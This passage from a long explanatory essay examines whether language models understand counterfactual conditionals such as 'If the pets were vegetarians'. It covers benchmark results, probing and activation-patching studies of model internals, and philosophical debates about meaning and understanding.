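The columns cover all items of each type, not just these two sentences. Llama 3.3 represents a group of eight models that treated every "if" as "if and only if", so they denied the consequent of both the money and the pizza sentences when the antecedent was false. A group of twelve, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, read every conditional as elementary logic defines it, so that a false antecedent implies nothing about the consequent. Falcon came closest to people on the pizza sentences, but only because it tended to answer "yes" to everything. Most models applied a single reading to every conditional, while people switched between two.

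Morosi and colleagues found almost no difference between languages, and no reliable difference between open and closed models or between models with and without special training in reasoning. They conclude that current models interpret the literal meaning of conditionals accurately but often miss what speakers imply.

That description of the answers seems right, but the scoring makes the models look worse than they are. Asked whether Paul got €50 "based on what Mary says", a careful reader might reply that her words don't settle it, since he could have earned the money some other way. This answer is literally correct, but it counted as an error. The phrase "based on what Mary says" also encourages a strict reading. People gave the expected answer about the pizza only 57% of the time, so many of them disagreed with the scoring too. It is more telling that so few models distinguished between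 the two types of sentence as people do.

### Premises that contradict the facts

Some recent tests measure how well models reason from false premises, rather than whether they recognize what a conditional implies. In *If Pigs Could Fly*, Ishwar Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) gave models logic problems whose statements clash with common knowledge. In an invented example, all birds live underwater and a sparrow is a bird, so sparrows live underwater. The logic is no harder than in a problem with true statements, but the models' accuracy was about 14 points lower. Accuracy improved when the prompt asked the models to say first whether the statements conflicted with their knowledge.

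Such a gap shows that knowledge interferes with reasoning, much as it slowed Ferguson's readers. The improvement from a simple reminder suggests that the models could often follow the premises but did not keep them separate from the facts. These problems use plain statements, though, so they test how a model reasons from a supposition it has been given, not whether it can recognize a supposition from the grammar of "if ... were".

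Wang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in long answers. Their test, WhatIfBench, has 220 open questions in science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. There is no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, grades each response in two ways. It breaks the answer into claims of cause and effect and checks what share of these links the answer explicitly supports. It also scores the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as staying within the supposition and explaining how one change leads to the next. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 came first:

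(65.9 + 63.3) / 2 = 64.6

Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 59.1, and the other four models scored between 52.0 and 56.3.

The grader has instructions to reject any causal link that an answer leaves implicit, even a plausible one, and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. A sensible but brief answer can therefore lose many points, so a score of 64.6 doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. The test also doesn't include scores for people, so we don't know what a well-informed human writer would get.

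The model used for grading could also be biased, especially since it and the top-scoring model both come from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking stayed the same, and GPT-5.5's score rose slightly, to 65.1. The final scores also correlated well with human judgments (0.83), though less well than two human judges' scores correlated with each other (0.94). The ranking is therefore probably sound, but the absolute scores depend on how strict the grading instructions are.

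Wang and colleagues' most relevant result, which the headline score doesn't show, is how often weak answers (those scoring below 60) drifted from the supposition, for example by slipping back into assumptions about the real world. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'. Every model more often failed to explain how one event would lead to another, one of them in 70% of its weak answers. So current models usually keep to the supposition, even when their answers are weak.

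### What this means for the GPT-3 tests

Later models have largely overcome GPT-3's difficulty in following a supposition. Questions like those in CRASS and IfQA are at least as demanding as those in the first experiment by Li and colleagues, and later models answer around nine in ten correctly. The 14-point drop in *If Pigs Could Fly* shows that false premises can still cause errors, but the models in that study are from an earlier generation than GPT-5.5.

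There is less evidence on whether models can return from a supposition to reality, which GPT-3 often failed to do. WhatIfBench penalises the opposite mistake, returning to reality too soon. A model that held on to every supposition would avoid that mistake but do badly on a text that continues "In reality, families feed cats with".

High scores on other counterfactual tests make it likely, but don't show, that newer models distinguish "if the pets were vegetarians" from "because the pets are vegetarians". It would be surprising if a model that can work out the highest mountain after an imaginary earthquake treated these two sentences alike. But neither CRASS nor IfQA requires the reader to infer from the verb forms that the supposition is false, and neither systematically sets this inference against a lexical cue as strong as "vegetarians". Newer models would choose fish only if their response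 to the grammar now outweighs that cue.

Better reasoning might even make models do worse on some of the original passages. In Ferguson's passage about Susan, who would have rushed to work if it had rained, the fitting ending depends on inferring that she did not rush. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did not make this kind of inference when Morosi and colleagues asked them about the unmown lawn. If their word probabilities follow the same strict logic as their answers, these models could infer that it did not rain and still have no basis for predicting that Susan would be late.

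## What happens inside the models

Test scores and word probabilities show how a model responds to "if the pets were vegetarians", but not what produces the response. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can record the numbers it calculates while making a prediction, and change some of them to see whether the prediction changes. Nobody has published such a study of Li, Yu and Ettinger's "if" and "because" sentences. The nearest studies examine small open models on related problems, such as distinguishing a cup's real colour from its colour in a painting.

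### Three possible mechanisms

The simplest possibility is that GPT-3 relied only on word association, so that "vegetarians" made "cabbages" more likely regardless of the grammar. Such a model would respond the same way to "if" and "because", so if GPT-3's different responses to them are real, it did more than associate words.

Another possibility is marker adjustment, in which words such as "if", "because" and "would" strengthen or weaken the association. Li, Yu and Ettinger suggested a rule of this kind for GPT-3. A model can follow such a rule without keeping any record of whether the pets are vegetarians.

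The most demanding possibility is a situation representation. The model would internally represent a situation in which the pets are vegetarians, mark it as imagined, and use both pieces of information in later predictions.

One way to distinguish the mechanisms is to add a new rule to the text, such as "Animals that eat meat sleep in the red barn, and all others sleep in the blue barn", followed by "In fact, the pets sleep in the". No training text links vegetarians with blue barns, so the model has to use what the text's first sentence conveyed about the pets.

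| Mechanism | New wordings | Longer distance | Later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word association | "if" and "because" never differ | "if" and "because" never differ | only words related to "vegetarians" change |
| Marker adjustment | works for common markers, may fail for rare ones ("Were the pets vegetarians") | weakens as the marker gets further away | changes related words, with little effect on the barns |
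| Situation representation | works for any wording that conveys the same situation | lasts until the text changes the situation | answers about food and barns agree |

The baseline preference gives a further clue. Let b be a model's preference for cabbages over fish with no first sentence, measured as a difference in log-probability, and let a be the pull of "vegetarians". Under marker adjustment, the preference after the first sentence is

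b + k × a

where the marker sets k. With invented numbers, if b is −1, a is 2, and k is 1 after "because" and 0.4 after "if", the results are +1 (cabbages) and −0.2 (fish, narrowly). Unless the marker reverses the association by making k negative, the result can't fall below −1. A model that concluded that the pets were not vegetarians could fall below it, because that is a reason to expect fish.

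GPT-3 preferred "fish" less often after "if" than with no first sentence. Marker adjustment predicts this, but a situation representation competing with a strong lexical cue could have the same effect. GPT-3's results were uneven when Li, Yu and Ettinger reworded the sentences, which also fits marker adjustment a little better, though some of the new wordings were awkward.

### Reading internal activity with a probe

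For every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers called activations. In the smallest GPT-2, each of the 12 layers produces 768 numbers per token. A probe is a classifier trained on these numbers. To build one for the pets example, a researcher could run 1,000 sentences through a model, save the activations at the last "pets", and label each sentence by whether the pets really are vegetarians. The researcher would then train the probe on 800 of the sentences and test it on the other 200.

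If every non-vegetarian example began with "if", the probe could score highly just by detecting a trace of that word. The test sentences should therefore use wordings that do not appear in the training set.

The probe may also learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model already represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the researcher gives each word a fixed random label, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. To use invented numbers, a probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one has a selectivity of only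 5 points, while a simpler probe that scores 96% and 70% has 26. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task, which assigns labels to words at random, is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. Selectivity is therefore only a rough guide to how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model.

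Even a perfect probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Elazar and colleagues tested for use in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing information from the activations and checking whether predictions got worse. They found that a probe's high accuracy did not mean that the model relied on that information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the argument into four checks: whether the information is there, whether removing it harms prediction, whether this does more harm than removing the same amount of random information, and whether putting it back restores performance. The paper repeats the original experiments with broadly the same outcome and proposes methods that remove less unrelated information.

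### Copying activity from one sentence to another

Activation patching is a causal intervention that moves information instead of deleting it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes running a model on two versions of a prompt, saving the activations from one, and inserting some of them into a new run on the other. The following proposed experiment, with invented numbers, shows how this could work for the pets.

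The two prompts are "If the pets were vegetarians, people would love them" and "Because the pets are vegetarians, people do love them". The word "do" in the second makes them equally long. Both then continue with "In fact, people feed the pets with". M is the log-probability of "fish" minus that of "cabbages".

1. Run the "if" prompt and save the activations. M is +0.4.
2. Run the "because" prompt. M is −0.8.
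3. Run the "because" prompt again, but at one layer replace the activations at the last "pets" with those saved from the "if" run. Let the model finish its calculation. M is now +0.1.
4. Calculate how much of the difference the patch restored:

R = (0.1 − (−0.8)) / (0.4 − (−0.8)) = 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75

An R of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an R of 1 means it fully reproduced the effect of "if". Here, three quarters of the effect passed through the activations at a word that is identical in both prompts. Patching "if" itself in an early layer would be much less informative, because it is almost the same as retyping the prompt.

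This result alone would fit either marker adjustment or a situation representation. A researcher could then add the rule about the barns and repeat the patch. If the patch also changed the pets' predicted location from the blue barn to the red one, that would favour a situation representation. In that case, activations saved from "Were the pets vegetarians" should have the same effect, but activations from another "because" sentence should not.

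### Keeping track of a described situation

To represent a situation, a model must keep track of the things a text describes, whether real or imagined. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for this ability in two transformers, BART and T5. One set of texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other came from a text game about rooms, chests and keys. The researchers first trained the models to continue such texts, then trained linear probes to recover the final state of each object.

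For T5, the probe got every beaker right in 14.3% of the texts and every fact right in 53.8% of the games. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start gave 0% and 9.7%. The improvement was smaller for single beakers, where the probe got 75.5% right, compared with 62.7% for assuming no change and 64.9% for a network with random parameters. So the probe found real information about the situation, but it made many errors.

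The causal intervention gives better evidence. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two versions of a text, one in which the first beaker is emptied and one in which the second is. In the activations from the first version, they replaced those for the second beaker with activations from the other version. The model had not received any text corresponding to this combination, but it should describe two empty beakers. T5's next instruction was then consistent with both being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original versions. For BART, the figure rose from about 20% or less to 57.7%.

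*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this tentative evidence for an approximate representation, which seems fair, since associations between neighbouring words seem unlikely to combine two changes so sensibly. But the result may not apply to GPT-3. The probed parts of BART and T5 process text in both directions, so the activations at a beaker's first description can reflect a later instruction to empty it. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, so its activations at earlier words can't reflect later ones. The instructions in these texts are also carried out within the story, so the models never had to mark a situation as imagined.

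Describing a situation also means recording who did what to whom. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) reported a result that seems to suggest that models neglect this. For each of two models, they measured how much the activations differed between every pair of sentences in a set, and then correlated the two models' differences. They then altered the sentences given to one of the models. Across 16 models, changes involving negation, such as changing "A person is riding the bicycle" to "Nobody is riding the bicycle", lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected it.

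Despite this result, a model may still represent who gave the advice. Wu and Khosla averaged the activations over all the words in a sentence, which may hide differences between individual words. Even if a model clearly separates the two sentences about advice, both may remain about equally far from a sentence about bicycles, so the overall pattern barely changes. The study measures how similar models are to each other, not what any of them uses to make predictions. It does show that models can have similar activations overall while representing the details of an event differently.

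### When the text contradicts what the model has learned

In the sentences about vegetarian cats, a supposition conflicts with stored knowledge. Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied a simpler conflict in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024). A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model could continue with the stored fact, "Apple", or copy "Google". They call the false statement counterfactual, but it contains no "if" or "would".

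Ortu and colleagues used 10,000 prompts for which the model could otherwise supply the fact. The smallest GPT-2, which Li, Yu and Ettinger also tested, scored the word from the prompt above the fact 96% of the time. Ortu and colleagues traced the competition between the two to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Several heads copied "Google", the word from the prompt, forward. Two others helped "Apple", the fact, mainly by lowering the score of "Google". When the researchers multiplied by five the weight that these two heads gave to "Google", a change to two of the model's 33,264 attention values, the fact scored higher 50% of the time instead of 4%.

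This resembles marker adjustment, since a few components strengthen or weaken a simple tendency and the model doesn't have to represent a world in which Google makes iPhones. But the heads may not have such clear roles in other models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the results on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B.

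*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) shows that a word's old association can stay active in a model even when the model follows a text that redefines the word. Wang adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. One prompt contains a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", followed by a request for a word related to "doctor". The control prompt defines a neutral word, such as "class", as "forest". Wang compared the log-probabilities of "forest" and "hospital" in both prompts.

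For the 2-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 2, "forest" led "hospital" by 8.03 when the defined word was "doctor", but by an average of 16.64 when it was a neutral word. The model still strongly favoured the correct answer, but the usual meaning of "doctor" roughly halved its lead. All 11 models tested, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, showed this interference when results were averaged over all items.

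Wang then used activation patching on five of the smaller models, with antonym items such as "small" redefined as "big". Copying activations from the neutral prompt at three words (the defined word, its new meaning and the defined word's later appearance) gave an average R between 0.92 and 1.06. When the activations for the new meaning came from a different item, R fell in all 142 cases, and its average became negative in every model. The prediction therefore depended on information in the activations at that word. But the other items usually had different new meanings, so the test doesn't show whether the missing information was the identity of the word or its link to the word being defined.

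GPT-3's choice of cabbages after "If the pets were vegetarians" therefore doesn't rule out a situation representation.

### Possible, imagined and actual

More recent work looks inside language models for a distinction between the real and the unreal. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday", respectively. They averaged the differences in activations between pairs of sentences from two categories to get a direction separating those categories. They then used that direction to classify sentences from other datasets.

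In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions worked as well as sentence probability or much better. For example, only 5% of people thought it possible that someone was about to clean a cloud. A statistical model based on the directions in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 predicted 9%, while one based on Gemma's sentence probabilities predicted 57%. The activations can therefore contain information that the probabilities obscure. The directions were less reliable in smaller models.

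But recognising that an event is impossible is different from recognising that a sentence presents it as imagined. Pets can eat cabbages, but "if" still suggests that these particular pets are not vegetarians. Lepori and colleagues also offer only preliminary evidence that the directions affect what models write.

Researchers can also easily mislabel a direction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) identified one that separated true answers from false ones. After an "opposite day" prompt, and especially after a few examples, the false answers moved to the "true" side. The direction may have tracked which answers suited the conversation rather than which were true.

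Some internal features respond to counterfactual marking itself. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature that is most active on "have" after "would", and less active on "would be" and "could have". When the researchers strengthened it, the model produced hypothetical statements even after "Photosynthesis is characterized by". A feature like this could supply the signal for marker adjustment, but the test doesn't show that the feature leads the model to conclude that anything is false.

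*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) is the study closest to the GPT-3 question, and it cites Li, Yu and Ettinger's work. A typical text describes a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. In other texts, the second colour belongs to a belief, a dream, a film, the past or a supposition ("If things were different, the cup would be green"). The main models were Qwen 2.5, Pythia and Falcon 3, each with about 3 billion parameters.

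In Qwen, probes at the last "cup" recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the other colour 94% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Steele and colleagues also searched for the smallest part of the activations that controlled the colour in the output. Copying no more than four directions from another prompt was enough to switch the colour every time, while copying one random direction in Qwen switched it about 58% of the time.

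They next tested whether directions trained on one kind of context worked on the others. They put the result on a scale where 0 is the rate for random directions and 1 is the rate within the original kind of context. With switching rates of 0.82 for other contexts, 0.33 for random directions and 1.00 for the original context, all within the ranges they report, the score is:

(0.82 − 0.33) / (1.00 − 0.33) ≈ 0.73

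The average scores were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon, all above the 0.7 threshold set in advance for a shared mechanism. A search for directions that switch an answer might find one that the model never uses by itself, but such a direction would be unlikely to work on beliefs and yesterday's events after training only on suppositions. The models apparently use a common tag for which context a colour belongs to. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a companion paper, reports that largely the same activations hold the colour for belief and reality, and that separate activations select between them.

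The evidence on the three predictions is mixed:

- **New wordings.** With four wordings for each kind of context, probes recovered the non-real colour 69% to 84% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for a single wording. That is lower but far above chance, and better than one would expect from a rule tied to particular phrases.
- **Longer distance.** When a text described two objects, the activations at one object's name favoured its own colours over the other's by only 7 to 9 points, and this advantage vanished within about 16 sentences of filler. The models seem to look the colour up again when they need it, not to carry it along.
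- **Later questions.** In one test, blue and green objects went to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing one part of Qwen's activations always changed the colour it reported but never who received the object. Changing another part always changed the recipient, but the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule.

The result for later questions is the hardest to reconcile with a single representation of the situation that all later predictions share. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found a similar split in three instruction-tuned models. On causal questions whose correct answers contradict common sense, probes recovered the right direction of cause and effect at least 94% of the time. The models were nearly always right when choosing between A and B, but often confidently gave the wrong answer when asked for yes or no.

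Steele and colleagues argue that their controls rule out the lexical cues that Li, Yu and Ettinger worried about. This is convincing for the cups, but the texts state the real colour, so the models never have to infer from "if" and "would" that something is false. A model could tag colours perfectly without inferring whether the pets are vegetarians.

### Which mechanism the evidence favours

Word association alone is too simple an explanation for any model in which interventions have worked. For the smallest GPT-2, the best evidence is that a few attention heads reduce copying, which is close to marker adjustment. In the open models with about 3 billion parameters, tags work across wordings and kinds of context, as a situation representation requires. But different activations control what these models report and what they infer, so the evidence favours a partial situation representation,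 at least when the text states both the real and the imagined facts.

Outside researchers can't settle the question for GPT-3 by looking inside the model, because OpenAI never released its weights (the parameters learned in training) and its online service gave users text and some probabilities but no activations. Li, Yu and Ettinger's published results fit marker adjustment at least as well as they fit a situation representation.

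Without access to GPT-3's weights, researchers could only vary the text and study the answers. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) did this with text-davinci-002, probably the version Li, Yu and Ettinger used. In one story, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up spilled water, and John later uses the object on a spill. Other versions changed one detail, such as using plastic bags instead of cloth. Musker and Pavlick asked the model whether the water was likely to have been wiped up, or whether the object was a mop. For a reader with a causal picture of the scene, replacing the cloth should matter more than changing Jane's reason for making the object.

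People's and GPT-4's answers generally followed this pattern. Text-davinci-002 showed no clear sign of it, even though it passed a simple test of what the words meant and Musker and Pavlick presented the stories in six ways. This is weak evidence that the model lacks a rich representation of the situation, because the stories contain no counterfactual marking and a model may represent something that doesn't show in its answers.

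Researchers could run the patching experiment on the pets sentences with an open model such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This would show how one large model handles "if" and "because", though GPT-3 may have handled them differently.

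## What would make sensitivity evidence of understanding

Researchers disagree about what understanding is, so even a full account of GPT-3's mechanism would not settle whether it understood "If the pets were vegetarians". Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a survey of language-processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% said yes and 49% said no.

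Some of this disagreement is about evidence and some is about the word "understand". It helps to write out the inference from Li, Yu and Ettinger's result as an argument:

1. The model responds differently to "if ... were" and "because ... are".
2. The response generalises to new words, wordings and tasks.
3. The best explanation is that the model represents what the two forms mean.
4. Representing what they mean is understanding, or part of it.

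Few critics deny that some models respond to such contrasts, though the evidence for GPT-3 rests on a small number of passages. Researchers who study shortcuts in language tests doubt that the response generalises. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that a model trained only on text could represent meanings. John Searle's Chinese room argument targets the last premise, since it implies that a program could handle every sentence correctly and still understand nothing. A defender has to answer all of these objections, because any one of them would be enough to defeat the argument.

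### Lookup tables and shortcuts

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that mimics intelligence by looking up its replies in an enormous table. With the right entries, Blockhead would choose fish after "if" and cabbages after "because", and it would also pass every rewording of the test. Hardly anyone would say it understood the sentences, so even behaviour that generalises perfectly doesn't guarantee that a system represents what sentences mean.

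No real model could be a complete Blockhead, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different strings of 20 words, and GPT-3 has fewer than 10¹² parameters. But a model can memorise common sentences and use some other method for the rest, and a single right answer doesn't show which method it used. Success on sentences unlike any in the training text is therefore better evidence of understanding than success on familiar ones.

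Shortcuts are a more realistic worry than lookup tables. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. One argument held that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did almost as well as people. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer whatever the argument was about. When they removed this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly chance.

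Mitchell and Krakauer warn that much larger models can pick up correlations too subtle for test designers to notice. They also ask whether a correlation should still be called spurious if it works everywhere. That seems the right question about "if" and "because". A rule that weakens the link between "vegetarians" and "cabbages" after "if" is a shortcut if it works only for familiar foods in familiar sentences. If it also worked for invented foods, new verb forms and questions about barns, it would be hard to say what the model was missing.

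GPT-3 did badly by this standard, since small rewordings shrank or reversed its response. The evidence for understanding is stronger in later models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate among linguists and cognitive scientists, grants that earlier models often relied on heuristics that could cause errors. It argues that current models do not rely purely on shallow heuristics, and that it is hard to claim that the best of them "do not understand language at all". One can accept this and still doubt that GPT-3 understood counterfactuals.

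### Can text alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, object to the whole approach. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A model trained only to predict strings is given many examples of e and none of i, so in their view it has nothing to learn the connection from.

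In their paper, Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and can get by in small talk. When a woman at the other end describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without knowing what a coconut is. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, they say the octopus would fail, because a useful answer requires connecting words to things. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they described the same emergency to it.

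This argument claims that the system lacks meaning and predicts that it will eventually say something that reveals this. The prediction has held up poorly, since models can now hold long, coherent conversations. The claim may still be true, because Bender and Koller could say that the models have only become better at imitation. They also defined a language model as a system trained only on string prediction. Modern chatbots don't fit that definition, and the version of GPT-3 that Li, Yu and Ettinger tested probably didn't either, if it had learned from human-written answers.

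The most precise reply is that text contains traces of what people mean, because people choose their sentences for reasons. After "I have two cats", nobody is likely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this idea into a proof. They began with an unrealistically simple speaker who picks sentences at random from those that he or she believes. If p(xy) is the probability of saying x and then y, then for such speakers:

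x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

For example, suppose that half of all speakers have one cat and half have two, and that each speaker chooses with equal probability among ten true sentences. Only speakers with two cats can say "I have two cats". The probability that a speaker says this and then "I have a cat" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, the same as the probability of saying "I have two cats" twice, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Saying "I have a cat" and then "I have two cats" also has a probability of 0.005, but everyone can say "I have a cat" twice, which has a probability of 0.01, so "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats".

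Merrill and colleagues then proved a similar result for speakers who try to be informative and brief:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The dollar sign marks the end of the text. Roughly, saying y after x adds as little as repeating y. A model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would therefore contain the information about which sentences entail which others, even if it had never encountered the things they describe.

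The proof assumes ideal speakers and an ideal model. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting alone would require about 10 billion sentences, about as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would require ten million times as many. A model would therefore have to estimate the probabilities of sentences that did not appear in its training data.

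Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It detected entailment better than chance, but on most of the material it had to be reversed, because entailed sentences were more likely to come next rather than less likely. People repeat themselves more than the theory predicts, for instance to explain a point. In six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most about 0.001%. On sentences that tested "and" and "or", the original test worked better than the reversed one.

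These results make it hard to argue that text carries no information about meaning, but they don't show that GPT-3 extracted the relevant information about counterfactuals. Neither paper directly covers the falsity inference, because it is not an entailment. Still, if it is an implicature, it also depends on speakers preferring informative sentences, so a similar argument might work.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal result on the other side. It considers a learner that can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, much as programmers write checks into their code. The learner can work out the language if each expression keeps the same value in every context. But the paper also constructs a class of languages, with expressions whose values change with context, for which no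 finite number of checks is enough. Natural languages are full of such expressions, including pronouns and "the pets". However, the proof concerns exact recovery of every language in the class, and the paper makes no strong claim about English. People understand each other without perfect recovery, so a model shouldn't need it either.

### Reference, roles and intentions

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject Bender and Koller's account of meaning. They point out that we would still recognise a postage stamp if it were made of glass, existed only online or were larger than a house, because of how the concept fits with others, such as payment, letters and delivery. On this theory, a concept's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, the part it plays in relation to other concepts. Whether a model has such concepts depends on how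 its internal states relate to each other, and nobody can determine those relations from its training data or objective.

One of their examples is itself a counterfactual: "If there was a King of San Francisco, he'd live in The Presidio". "King of San Francisco" refers to nobody, but we can still reason about this king. The theory also suits the GPT-3 case unusually well because "if" doesn't refer to any object. An octopus that had never encountered a coconut would lack something important about the meaning of "coconut", but it couldn't lack anything about "if" in that way. Knowing what "if" means is mostly knowing what follows from a supposition and what doesn't.

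This sets a demanding standard, though. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. A model that has learned to associate "vegetarians" with "cabbages" has learned part of the role of "vegetarian". To learn the role of "if", it would also need to treat the pets as vegetarians only within the supposition.

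Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that even playing its role perfectly isn't enough to give a word meaning. An electronic AND-gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The word "and" follows the same pattern, but the gate may only be switching a light. On their account, the pattern means "and" only if the things it joins are already claims that can be true or false. In the pets example, this implies that a model can't get the meaning of "if" from its role unless "the pets are vegetarians" already means something to it.

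This returns us to the question of how a model's words could be about anything. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) answer with the example of Luke, a student who reads the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and texts it to a friend. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this, but Luke has still said something about the mathematician Peano, despite knowing almost nothing about him. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would have said nothing. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he got it from people whose own use goes back to Peano. The words in a language model's training text have the same history, so the model's words may refer too. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they have no decisive argument that a model counts as a member of the community of speakers who use those words.

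Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention. In an example they take from Saul Kripke, a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Intentions also determine whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models have no suitable intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever of the two is meant.

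That last point is true only of the first step. Millière explains that older models gave each word a single fixed list of numbers, whereas current networks build representations that vary with the context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require only that an unspoken intention be an internal representation that helps to cause the output, which is a fairly low bar. The tags for real and imagined colours that Steele and colleagues manipulated seem to be modest examples. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that the tags concern tokens rather than cups, and the dispute would then be about reference again.

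Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, referring to something takes too little knowledge to show understanding. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and most people can talk about elms without being able to recognise one. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) finds that the history of a model's words may explain their connection to earlier human uses but leaves something "underdescribed". The history of "vegetarians" is also the same whether or not a model responds to "if". Reference therefore helps to answer Bender and Koller, but it adds no evidence that a particular model understands.

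### What counts as understanding

In Searle's 1980 argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. People outside think somebody in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is not understanding, however good the answers are. The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand. Searle answered that the person could memorise the books and still not know what any of the words meant.

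People's intuitions about the room may depend on whether they think understanding requires conscious experience. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) separates the two ideas with the philosophers' zombie, a being exactly like a human except that it has no experiences. Readers who deny that the zombie understands treat consciousness as a requirement. For them, no experiment with "if" and "because" could show that a model understands, since the zombie would pass it too. Readers who think the zombie understands can then ask what abilities or internal states matter.

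*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding of a subject as the ability to answer questions about it satisfactorily. Nobody can ask every question, so a tester must estimate the result from a sample. On this definition a sufficiently large Blockhead would understand, which many people will find hard to accept. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a related but more practical approach. We say that other people understand things because this lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work, and we can apply the same test to a model. GPT-3 would not have done well, since someone who assumed that it understood "If the pets were vegetarians" would have predicted fish and been wrong slightly more often than right.

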